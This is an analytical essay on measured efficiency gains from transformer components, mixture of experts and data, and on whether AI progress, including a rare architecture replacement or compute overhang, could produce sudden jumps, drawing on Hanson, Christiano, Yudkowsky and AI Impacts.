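The SwiGLU result is also less independent than it looks, because Shazeer was a co-author and his own earlier experiment used a T5 model of about the same size, trained for the same number of steps.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 23 billion tokens. They scored each model on 12 benchmarks and trained the baseline three times to see how much scores vary by chance. After they corrected for making 19 comparisons, only two changes still counted as improvements. Softpick, a replacement for softmax that can give a token a weight of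 exactly zero, raised the average score from 48.3 to 49.2. HybridNorm, which combines pre-norm attention with post-norm feed-forward sublayers, raised it to 49.0.

At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm diverged in all three attempts, and the vectors grew as is typical of post-norm. Zhao and colleagues did not tune each method, so a different training recipe might have prevented the divergence.

They also found that loss can be a poor guide to ability. Replacing softmax with a sigmoid raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut the average score by 16 points. This mismatch occurred mainly with changes to the output of attention, so there is less reason to doubt loss measurements for components like RMSNorm or SwiGLU.

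### Single gains and the combined gain

Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, in a model with 3.6 million parameters, gave these compute-equivalent gains:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| Sines and cosines to rotary positions | 1.44 |
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, both pre-norm | 1.09 |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

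Estimates of a component's efficiency gain vary between experiments. For rotary positions, Gundlach and colleagues cite one earlier estimate of 10% to 30% and another of 70%. They also found that papers introducing a method usually reported larger gains than later tests did.

Multiplied together, the single gains come to 3.55. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with all the older choices at once. The modern version needed only 1.33 times less compute to reach the same loss. They found a similar shortfall when they started from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading kind of recurrent network before the transformer. Multiplying the steps predicted a gain of 21.7 from the LSTM to the modern transformer, and the measured gain was 7.9. (In the version of November 2025, these figures were 16.7 and 6.3.)

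Their explanation is that parts depend on each other. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved. An ablation can exaggerate a component's improvement in the same way, because it puts one old component among new ones that may not suit it.

But the size of the shortfall depends on how the gain is estimated. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. A comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7, which is much closer to 3.55. So the combined gain of these changes at this small scale is somewhere between 1.3 and 2.7, and the experiment can't narrow that range.

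### The gain from recurrent networks to transformers

To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They fitted each family with the curve

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where C is training compute and A and α are fitted constants. The 1.9 stands for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A larger α means that the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows.

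| Model | α | Extra compute needed to halve the removable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000 times |

With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The same increase multiplies the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one by only about 1.1. Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between the two transformers' exponents as negligible, but if it were real and continued for eight more tenfold increases in compute, it would roughly double the gain from the new components.

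They then extended the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, which gave a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Source of the gain | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else | 2.6 |

The middle row covers a change in how developers split compute between model size and data, which left the transformer block itself unchanged. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models, so that ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed with their Chinchilla model that size and data should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. The efficiency lost by following the older rule grows with scale, from a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7 at 10²³, according to Gundlach and colleagues' formula.

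The last row is close to the product of 1.33 for the new components and 2 for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2 from the literature. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms. By that measure, the first two rows account for almost 90% of the total and the new components for less than 4%.

The total is much less certain than the shares. The November 2025 version put it at 6,930, as did Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML conference in 2026. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In each case, most of the gain still came from the transformer and the better balance of model size and data.

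Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, points out that the method extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve may also underestimate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort could have improved the LSTM.

### Progress depends on the baseline

When gains grow with scale, the measured speed of progress depends on the older method used for comparison. Suppose a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, increasing only the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. If mixture of experts provides a constant gain, the model's gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x, so measured progress is zero.

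Both measurements are correct, but only the second shows that the developer has invented nothing since the first year. A high growth rate measured against an old baseline is therefore weak evidence that developers are still finding new ideas.

This also means that much of the past efficiency gain depended on growing compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from the first version of the paper. Between 2017 and 2025, the gain over the LSTM reached a factor of 21,400 at the compute that leading models used. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have been a factor of 155, and most of that would have come from the original switch to the transformer.

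### The older estimate of threefold yearly gains

The figures above are an attempt to explain a well-known estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a statistical model that separates the effects of more compute and a later date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), a gain of about 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 22,000 times.

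Gundlach and colleagues' total efficiency gain of 3,360 times over 11 years is about 2.1 times a year, compounded. It leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, compared with 3.2 for the earlier total. They suggest that the rest may come from data selection, better tokenizers and many small innovations.

The estimate of 2.8 comes from a statistical model that assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, as Ho's later article for Epoch AI explains. But developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and the model can't separate the effects of the two. Correcting for this could make the yearly growth as much as nine times slower, according to a critique by Whitfill. Ho's best guess in the article is still higher than the earlier estimate, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. That guess includes improvements after pretraining and better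 data, so it doesn't describe architecture alone.

### Model recipes compared with data

Data is the main rival explanation, and few experiments have tested it directly. In September 2026, researchers published one that crossed model recipes with datasets, using one open recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered Ultra-FineWeb. All the models used the same tokenizer and texts of 2,048 tokens. Losses on different datasets can't be compared, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

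At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest recipe gave a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 over the oldest, and the newest dataset gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest. The recipe includes the optimizer and initialization, so the block's components account for only part of the 3.7.

Changing both recipe and data improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. This is again less than the product of the separate gains, 3.7 and 12.0, which is 44. The researchers describe the two improvements as mostly independent because adding their separate effects on the benchmark score explained 88% of the variation. This is consistent with the smaller combined gain, since effects that add up in a score need not multiply when converted into compute.

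The researchers note that their largest runs used about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute and that they tuned mainly the learning rate. They add that filtered data may help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from almost all data. A large model would also have to repeat a small filtered dataset many times.

The results also depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which includes program code, patents and medical papers, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 therefore applies to small models on these tasks, and the gap could be narrower or wider in a frontier model.

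Training costs give a rough check. Nanochat, a small open model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it took three hours on eight H100 chips and cost about $73. Training GPT-2 took a week on 32 of Google's TPUv3 chips and cost about $43,000, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, suggests that this factor might divide into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. The split is a guess, and it is not independent evidence because its author had read the work of Gundlach and colleagues. But the factor of 5 for learning methods over seven years is 1.26 times a year, almost the same as the 1.24 for recipes in the crossed experiment.

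| Comparison | Measured by | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published models, 2012–2023 (Ho and colleagues) | Loss on standard texts | 2.8 |
| LSTM to transformer with mixture of experts (Gundlach and colleagues) | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1 |
| Model recipes, 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 1.24 |
| Datasets, 2019–2025 | Ten benchmarks | 1.51 |
| Recipes and datasets together | Ten benchmarks | 1.57 |
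| GPT-2 to nanochat, 2019–2026 | Cost of equal benchmark scores | 2.5 |

The highest rates in the table include gains from switching to the transformer or from cheaper hardware. The recipe experiment, which started with a transformer and measured compute instead of price, has the lowest rate.

### Mixture-of-experts gains grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues put the efficiency gain from mixture of experts at a factor of 2, which is probably too low for recent models. They assumed this figure because small experiments can't easily test the method, and they left open whether the gain changes with scale.

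Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group to compare mixture-of-experts models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. The compute-equivalent gain rose as a power law in compute and was larger when each token used a smaller share of the experts. For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, they predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP.

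To test the prediction, researchers trained two models on the same trillion tokens: one with 17.5 billion parameters that uses 0.85 billion of them for each token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The first reached a slightly lower loss with less than a seventh of the compute.

Training both models on the same data may not be the fairest comparison, because the best balance between model size and data differs between the two designs. Tian and colleagues found that a mixture of experts does best with fewer active parameters and more data. A commenter on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a forum post about Gundlach and colleagues' paper, argues that many comparisons underestimate the gain for this reason. The commenter estimated a gain of about 3 times when a model uses one expert in 8, and 6 times when it uses one in 32, based on curves in *Parameters vs FLOPs*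 (2025), which compares designs at equal compute.

Forethought cites another paper that found a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. The estimates of the gain vary widely, but both papers that Forethought cites found that it grows with compute. By contrast, *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that an earlier study, by Clark and colleagues in 2022, saw diminishing returns as models grew. That study kept the dataset fixed, which would disadvantage a design that needs more data.

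If the gain were 7 instead of 2, the last row of Gundlach and colleagues' split would rise from 2.6 to about 9, and the total to almost 12,000. The larger gain doesn't contradict their result for 2023, since they say the better ways of scaling the number of experts came later. But it means that replacing one sublayer can bring a gain that grows with scale, which matters for whether a rare change could cause a jump.

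For mixture-of-experts models, the best design by FLOP count is not the best choice on a real cluster. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that using a smaller share of the experts lowered the achievable loss at every compute budget. As that share shrank, the best number of active parameters fell and the total number of parameters rose. The additional parameters take up memory, and the chips must exchange data to reach the right experts.

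### What a count of FLOP leaves out

The main objection to all these estimates is that the new components made larger training runs possible, a benefit that small runs can't measure. The researchers who ran the crossed experiment raise this objection themselves, and think better model designs helped more by making additional compute usable than by saving compute. Gundlach and colleagues likewise say that several of the changes they tested improved stability much more than efficiency.

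The evidence is strongest for stability. The retro transformer, which uses post-norm, scaled almost as well as the modern one, but only up to 29 million parameters. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a post-norm model with 3.2 billion parameters performed far worse than a pre-norm model one eighth its size. The retro transformer's scaling curve probably no longer holds at that scale, so a gain of 1.33 would greatly understate the value of pre-norm.

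The efficiency measurements leave out almost all effects on memory and long texts. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary positions to depend on text length, but they trained on texts of 128 tokens, which are too short to test whether rotary positions help a model use a long document. None of these experiments can show the benefit of grouped-query attention, which comes during generation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts latent attention and YaRN in a separate category of methods that make long contexts practical. The post calls them probably very important but gives no number for them.

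Gains in chip use are easier to measure but harder to attribute to either software or added compute. FlashAttention shortens training but slightly increases the number of operations, so it counts as a small loss when efficiency is measured in FLOP. The blog post gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' top speed, drops to 40% when it buys more chips because they have to exchange more data, and returns to 60% with better software. The software made training 1.5 times faster, but anyone comparing the company before and after would see only more chips at the same efficiency and credit the whole gain to compute. Counting the software as a separate 1.5-fold gain on top of the extra chips would count it twice.

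The post also argues that such savings have a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip. FlashAttention's history fits this. Version 2 made better use of the same chip than version 1 did. Versions 3 and 4 were essential on faster chips, but they only restored a similar share of the top speed and did not compound the earlier gain.

Because of these omissions, the estimates understate the components' value by an unknown amount. Measuring that value directly would require training a 2017-style block with the compute of a current frontier model. The post-norm results suggest that this run might diverge. If it did, the compute-equivalent gain would have no finite value, because no amount of compute would bring the old recipe to the same loss.

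## The case that change by small parts makes sudden jumps unlikely

Most exchanged components brought modest gains in efficiency, and within a few years most developers used much the same ones. This suggests that AI capability will also rise without sudden jumps. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Each improvement brings a small gain in efficiency.
2. Improvements arrive separately, over years.
3. A small gain in efficiency brings a small gain in capability.
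4. Capability in the field as a whole is therefore unlikely to jump.
5. Many teams look for improvements and copy the ones that others find.
6. No single laboratory is therefore likely to get far ahead.

The two conclusions are independent. If a team published a method that made training a hundred times more efficient and every developer adopted it within a month, the field would improve suddenly, but no laboratory would gain a lead. A laboratory that kept many small improvements secret could get far ahead without a sudden jump.

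### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to help forecast AI, measures a jump by how many years early the progress came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that scored 600 five years ago and had been gaining two points a year. If a new version scores 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

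The same method works for compute-equivalent gains. If the compute used to train leading models grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, a gain of G equals ln G / ln 4.1 years of that growth.

| Gain | Example | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.17 | GELU to SwiGLU | 6 weeks |
| 1.2 | | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1.33 | All the newer components together, low estimate | 10 to 11 weeks |
| 2.7 | The same, high estimate | 8 months |
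| 7 | Mixture of experts at 10²² FLOP | 17 months |
| 10 | | 20 months |
| 17 | | 2 years |

Twelve gains of 1.2x multiply to 8.9x, which is worth almost 19 months of progress. If they arrive one per quarter, they make progress about 50% faster for three years, and no quarter looks very different from the one before. A single gain of 8.9x leads to the same place after three years, but all 19 months arrive at once, so other developers and governments have no time to respond along the way.

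These figures measure the earlier rate of progress by growth in compute alone. If efficiency also improves by a factor of 2.8 each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the combined growth is about 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals only 11 months of progress, and a 1.2-fold gain equals about four weeks.

Small gains can still add up to a lead for one laboratory. Suppose a laboratory finds a gain of 1.2 every three months, and its rivals find nothing themselves but match each gain after 14 months, the lag for RoPE. The laboratory will usually hold four or five gains its rivals lack, together worth about seven months of compute growth. Rivals with their own discoveries would shorten this lead. But RoPE was published, and rivals may need longer to match a secret method.

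### Hanson on the size of innovations

The economist Robin Hanson argues from research on innovation in general, which finds that most of the value usually comes from many small innovations. He concludes that one team could get far ahead only if AI progress were unusually lumpy, meaning that it came in fewer and larger pieces than progress elsewhere. He still expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but thinks it will be spread across the world. He accepts that very large advances sometimes occur, and gives nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as examples.

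Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated Hanson about this in 2008, offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample. This Google DeepMind program taught itself the board game Go without human knowledge of it and played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should hardly change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

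Hanson also proposed a test using citations. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning has unusually large advances, its citations should be concentrated in fewer papers than in other fields. He expected little difference.

The test may be too weak to settle the question. Scientists are more likely to cite a paper that already has many citations, which could produce the same curve in every field however large its advances are. Hanson acknowledged that citations might also follow an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, although he thought this unlikely. He later suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant. Compute-equivalent gains would be an even more direct measure, but researchers have measured them for only a few methods.

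### Christiano on crowded fields

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects AI systems to become more useful gradually. In a debate transcript he published with Ngo and colleagues, he argued that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that larger potential rewards attract more people. He also argued that doing much better will probably take more work in areas that more people have already searched.

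In an earlier part of the debate, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano contrasted innovations with industries. An innovation usually has little effect on the world at first, and becomes more like an industry as people invest in it. He thought that by 2021 new ideas in deep learning were increasingly worth only about as much as a modest increase in model size. The later measurements of components like SwiGLU and RMSNorm fit that view.

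Go is a harder case for Christiano. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate in about five years. Christiano allowed for better hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences between strong programs, and still put the jump at about 10 years of progress. He attributed it to how little anyone had previously invested in Go.

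Yudkowsky suspected that people who find smooth trends choose their measure after the fact. Christiano answered that his Go graph dated from 2014, before DeepMind's programs. Even so, his own estimate shows that AI can jump ahead by years of progress on a task when a well-funded team enters a neglected area. Many teams work on language models, but they can still neglect some approaches. Similarly, many people were working on flight when the Wright brothers began, but most flew balloons and airships.

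Christiano still gives about a one-third chance to a fast takeoff, in which AI transforms the world with little warning, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a gradual takeoff, as he defines it, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be far faster than today's growth, which doubles output about every 25 years. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* also explains that gradual change can be fast, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. It reports Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

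### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes AI Impacts' search for jumps in 38 historical trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and a new class of superconductors, each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend. Such jumps happened in 32% of the trends, at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, and accounted for 14% of total progress.

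The researchers mostly chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these rates are loose upper bounds for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 had a big jump and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rate of 8%. As a rough check, a commenter from AI Impacts said the group had studied eight of the 50 and found clear, large jumps in three. The author made the judgments alone, mostly from Wikipedia articles, and warned that an interest in jumps might lead to finding too many.

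Neither survey provides much evidence about jumps of one to five years, the size that matters for AI. AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years. Compute grows 4.1 times a year, or about 1.3 million times in ten years, so a single efficiency gain would have to be that large to count. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in either of its AI trends, image recognition and computer chess. But AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was a few years ahead of a short earlier trend in image recognition, and one chess program was four or five years ahead of its trend. Both would count as sudden jumps under the definition used here.

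Some of the survey's patterns support the gradual view. Jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of ships, than in other measures (4.6 per trend versus 0.7, including smaller and less certain jumps). We would expect this if steady effort makes progress smoother, since people care more about what a product does overall than about any one feature.

It seems intuitive that technologies made of more parts would progress more smoothly, because a jump in one part would matter less. Grace lists this as an open question. The eight trends closest to basic physics, which should depend on few parts, were not especially jumpy, so the survey does not directly support the idea that the transformer's many parts make jumps less likely.

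### Small changes with large effects

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a small technical change can have a large effect. Discussing Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether an AI slightly less advanced than another would be nearly as powerful. Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of 20 crucial ideas need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, for example, added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go.

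Yudkowsky's other example is a nuclear reactor. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, and after 10,000 generations less than 0.01% of the neutrons remain. If the ratio is 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. He thinks AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold, where a slight improvement in the system would start runaway growth.

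One of AI Impacts' own cases shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes flew faster and farther each year, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. In 1903, the Wright brothers' plane was about as fast as a good ocean liner. When a plane first crossed without stopping, in 1919, it was around four times faster than the fastest liner. The record jumped by as much as it would have risen over centuries at its earlier rate, although anyone following the range and speed of planes could have predicted the jump.

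Christiano answers that developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so if a general ability is valuable, they will build a weak form of it as early as possible and improve it from there. He gives the same answer to Yudkowsky's example of humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar but whose effects on the world are not. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in those areas. AI companies do select for usefulness and would probably have found such changes sooner. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can make a mind much more general, whether or not anyone was aiming for it.

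AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks) considers the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, whose discovery could bring a large jump. AI Impacts answers that large jumps have been rare even though people have invented many simple things, but it treats the question as open.

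People disagree about how much such base rates should count. In the discussion with Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger said that the effect of a new bomb or a new kind of mind depends on how it works, and that the history of steam engines and telescopes provides almost no evidence about it. Rohin Shah replied that jumps might be rare across many fields for a reason nobody has identified. He would start from about a 5% chance of a jump and change that estimate only after learning something specific about the technology. Such specific evidence exists for replacements within the transformer, and most of it points to small gains, but there is much less evidence about a new kind of system.

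### Whether the transformer was one step

The transformer had predecessors, although it looks like a counterexample to gradual progress. In *A Bear Case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that AGI would need a new architecture. Ruthenis argued in the comments that technology does not advance by continuous small changes, and gave two examples: the aeroplane, which nobody invented by adjusting carriages, and the move from simple neural networks to transformers.

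Another participant, Thomas Kwa, answered that researchers had first invented skip connections (also called residual connections) and several generations of recurrent networks, and that the move from the LSTM to the transformer was at most a single step. A third commenter said that even this step had smaller parts, since translation systems had used attention for three years before the transformer and other researchers had already tried self-attention, in which a text attends to itself. The 2017 paper combined these with several new ideas.

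The design appears to have changed gradually, but performance may not have, because several old ideas can produce a large gain when someone first combines them well. Kwa, however, pointed to a graph of language-model perplexity over time that showed no clear jump when transformers arrived and perhaps faster improvement afterwards. He gave even odds that another major architecture would only change the rate of improvement. Researchers were already disputing the size of the transformer's advantage over LSTMs in 2021.

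A better example of gradual progress from the same discussion is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Participants made training 15 times faster with 21 innovations, which changed almost every part of the model and its code. If each had contributed equally, it would have made training about 14% faster. Many small gains can thus add up to a large one. But the participants were improving an existing design, so the contest isn't evidence of how often a different design would do better.

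### Parts that work only together

Testing one change at a time can miss a valuable combination. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its accuracy surprised specialists even after the success of the first AlphaFold. He suggests that most of its ideas had precedents in AI research, and that DeepMind's advantage was knowing how to combine them.

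The same could happen with parts of a language model. The 19 changes that Zhao and colleagues tested separately form 171 pairs and 969 groups of three, far too many to train at a useful size. Researchers would almost certainly miss a pair of changes that work together but are useless or harmful alone. Latent attention is a mild example of one part depending on another, because it needed its own rotary key.

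In the available measurements, the combined gain of the newer components was below the product of their individual gains, so combining them gave no improvement beyond what those gains would predict. However, developers had mostly chosen these components because each worked well alone. Combinations of rejected components could behave differently, and hardly anyone has tested them.

### Components are a biased sample

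The history of components also leaves out most of the changes that could cause a jump, because it covers only replacements of single parts. SwiGLU can improve the feed-forward sublayer, but it can't remove a limit that attention or the training method imposes. An invention that makes the whole block unnecessary does not appear in a list of replacement parts, however large its effect, so counting replacements is a poor way to estimate how often architectures change suddenly.

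Cost adds to this bias, because developers prefer parts that they can test cheaply in an existing model. Such tests favour changes that help immediately, at small scale and with existing settings. An idea that needs new software, different training or a much larger model is more likely to fail the test, even if it would eventually improve the model more.

The bias makes small gains more likely in the record, but a component that fits into an existing place can still bring a large one. A mixture of experts replaces only the feed-forward sublayer, yet one estimate puts its gain at 20-fold, or just over two years of compute growth. This gain probably did not arrive all at once, since developers moved from a few large experts to many small ones over several years. Pre-norm may also bring a large gain in large models.

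### Estimating the chance of a rare event

Even an unbiased record of eight years would be weak evidence about rare events. Suppose that no replacement of a component between 2018 and 2025 counts as a jump, and that each year is independent. The probability of eight years without a jump would be 43% if the chance of a jump were 10% a year, and 92% if it were 1% a year. The record is therefore only about twice as likely under the lower rate.

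Over the next ten years, a rate of 1% a year gives about a 10% chance of at least one jump, and a rate of 10% a year gives about 65%. Someone who thought the higher rate more likely before looking at the record could reasonably still think so afterwards.

Data on more gains of all sizes would help more in estimating the chance of a jump than further years without one. Grace suggests studying the sizes of the ordinary steps in a trend, because their distribution might indicate how likely a very large step is. For transformers, that would require measuring both new architectures and new parts at more than one scale, including ideas that failed or were never published.

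## Why a rare replacement of the architecture could still cause a jump

A new architecture could still cause a jump, even though new components have brought only small gains, because its advantage can keep growing as developers use more compute. If developers find such a design late, they get all at once the gain that an earlier discovery would have given them gradually over years. Gundlach and colleagues interpret their measurements similarly, as long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare changes of architecture.

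### How a better exponent becomes a growing gain

Suppose two designs have the same irreducible loss, the part that no model can remove. With training compute C, the removable loss is A × C^(−a) for the old design and B × C^(−b) for the new one, where b is larger than a. If the two designs have equal loss at compute C₀, then raising compute from C₀ to C divides the removable loss by (C/C₀)^a in the old design and by (C/C₀)^b in the new one.

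A developer now trains the new design with compute C. The old design needs a larger amount, C′, to reach the same loss, so

(C′/C₀)^a = (C/C₀)^b.

Taking the a-th root of both sides gives C′/C₀ = (C/C₀)^(b/a). The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, so

gain = (C/C₀)^(b/a − 1).

Only the ratio of the exponents matters. The table gives the gain for three ratios, assuming the designs tie at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The last row converts the gain at 10²⁶ FLOP into years of compute growth at 4.1-fold a year.

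| Compute of the new design, in FLOP | Ratio 1.05 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.3 | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| 10²² | 1.6 | 10 | 36 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.0 | 32 | 220 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.5 | 100 | 1,300 |
| Years of growth at 10²⁶ | 0.7 | 3.3 | 5.1 |

The first ratio is close to the one Gundlach and colleagues found between their modern and retro transformers, and the last is the one they found between the transformer and the LSTM. Their fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest compute used in the fits, so nobody has observed the two designs performing equally at that scale.

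With less compute than the level at which the two designs tie, the design that is better at scale performs worse. With a ratio of 1.25, a test at 10¹⁶ FLOP would show a gain of 0.32, meaning the new design needs about three times as much compute as the old one. A researcher with little compute would reasonably reject it. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse in small tests but would do better if scaled up.

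The gain also depends on which design's compute is held fixed. In the example, the new design with 10²⁶ FLOP matches the old one with 10²⁸, a gain of 100. But the old design with 10²⁶ FLOP matches the new one with 2.5 × 10²⁴, a gain of 40. Gundlach and colleagues hold the old design's compute fixed, so their gains grow more slowly with compute than those from the formula above, although the curves are the same.

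### How delay turns the gain into a jump

A growing gain does not by itself cause a jump. Suppose developers adopt the new design as soon as it ties with the old one, and their compute grows 4.1-fold a year. With a ratio of 1.25, they progress as fast as if they had kept the old design and increased its compute 5.8-fold a year. After 13 years they reach 10²⁶ FLOP and the full hundredfold gain, but no single year stands out. Thomas Kwa had this case in mind when he thought a new architecture might only change the rate of improvement.

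If they discover the design only after those 13 years, the whole gain arrives with the first large model. In general, T years after the tie, the jump is worth

T × (b/a − 1)

years of compute growth. The growth rate itself cancels out, because faster growth makes the gain larger and each year of progress larger too. With a ratio of 1.25, every four years of delay add one year to the jump. With 1.05 it takes 20 years of delay to add one, so even if the newer components did improve the exponent slightly, adopting them late would hardly have caused a jump.

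So a sudden jump needs a much better exponent as well as a long delay, and both curves must keep their shape over many powers of ten.

### Unused compute

A new design discovered late could have a larger effect if it could immediately use hardware that had already been built. Writers on AI often call this unused compute a compute overhang.

Suppose the old design hardly improves beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers stop there, even though they have enough chips for 10²⁶, and use the rest for other work. Then someone finds the new design, again with a ratio of 1.25 and a tie at 10¹⁸. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is worth 32 times as much compute in the old design. Developers now also have a reason to use the rest of their chips, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is worth 10²⁸ in the old design. That is 10,000 times the compute of the last model they trained, or about six and a half years of growth. Half of those years come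 from the better design and half from chips the developers already had.

Replacing the architecture avoids most of the wait involved in building data centres, which takes years. Moving existing chips to a new training run may take only weeks or months.

Transformers have kept improving with larger training runs, so developers have had good reason to use the hardware they can get. A new architecture would still bring its own gain at the current scale, but the extra factor from idle or badly used chips would be smaller than in the example, unless transformers stop improving with scale while developers keep adding hardware.

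### The 2021 argument about a delayed transformer

The transformer itself is the obvious test case, and people argued about it in the 2021 debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky over how gradually AI will advance. Christiano said that neither the move from the LSTM to the transformer nor mixture of experts was a good example of a jump, because the effects were not that large. He said he would be surprised if a change of that kind made the difference between an algorithm that scaled and one that did not.

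A commenter answered that the transformer had done this. Almost nobody had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and the commenter thought this was because LSTMs gained too little from further scaling. A study of speech models had found exponents of 0.197 for transformers and 0.167 for LSTMs, a ratio of 1.18. The commenter extended these curves by a factor of 36,400, to the compute of GPT-3, and got an advantage of about 6.4. The formula above gives nearly the same number. The commenter considered this a lower bound because the speech models were already close to their irreducible loss.

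The commenter then imagined a world without transformers. OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 without success, and the field would have continued with small recurrent networks. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so the later the transformer arrived, the more compute would have been available for it.

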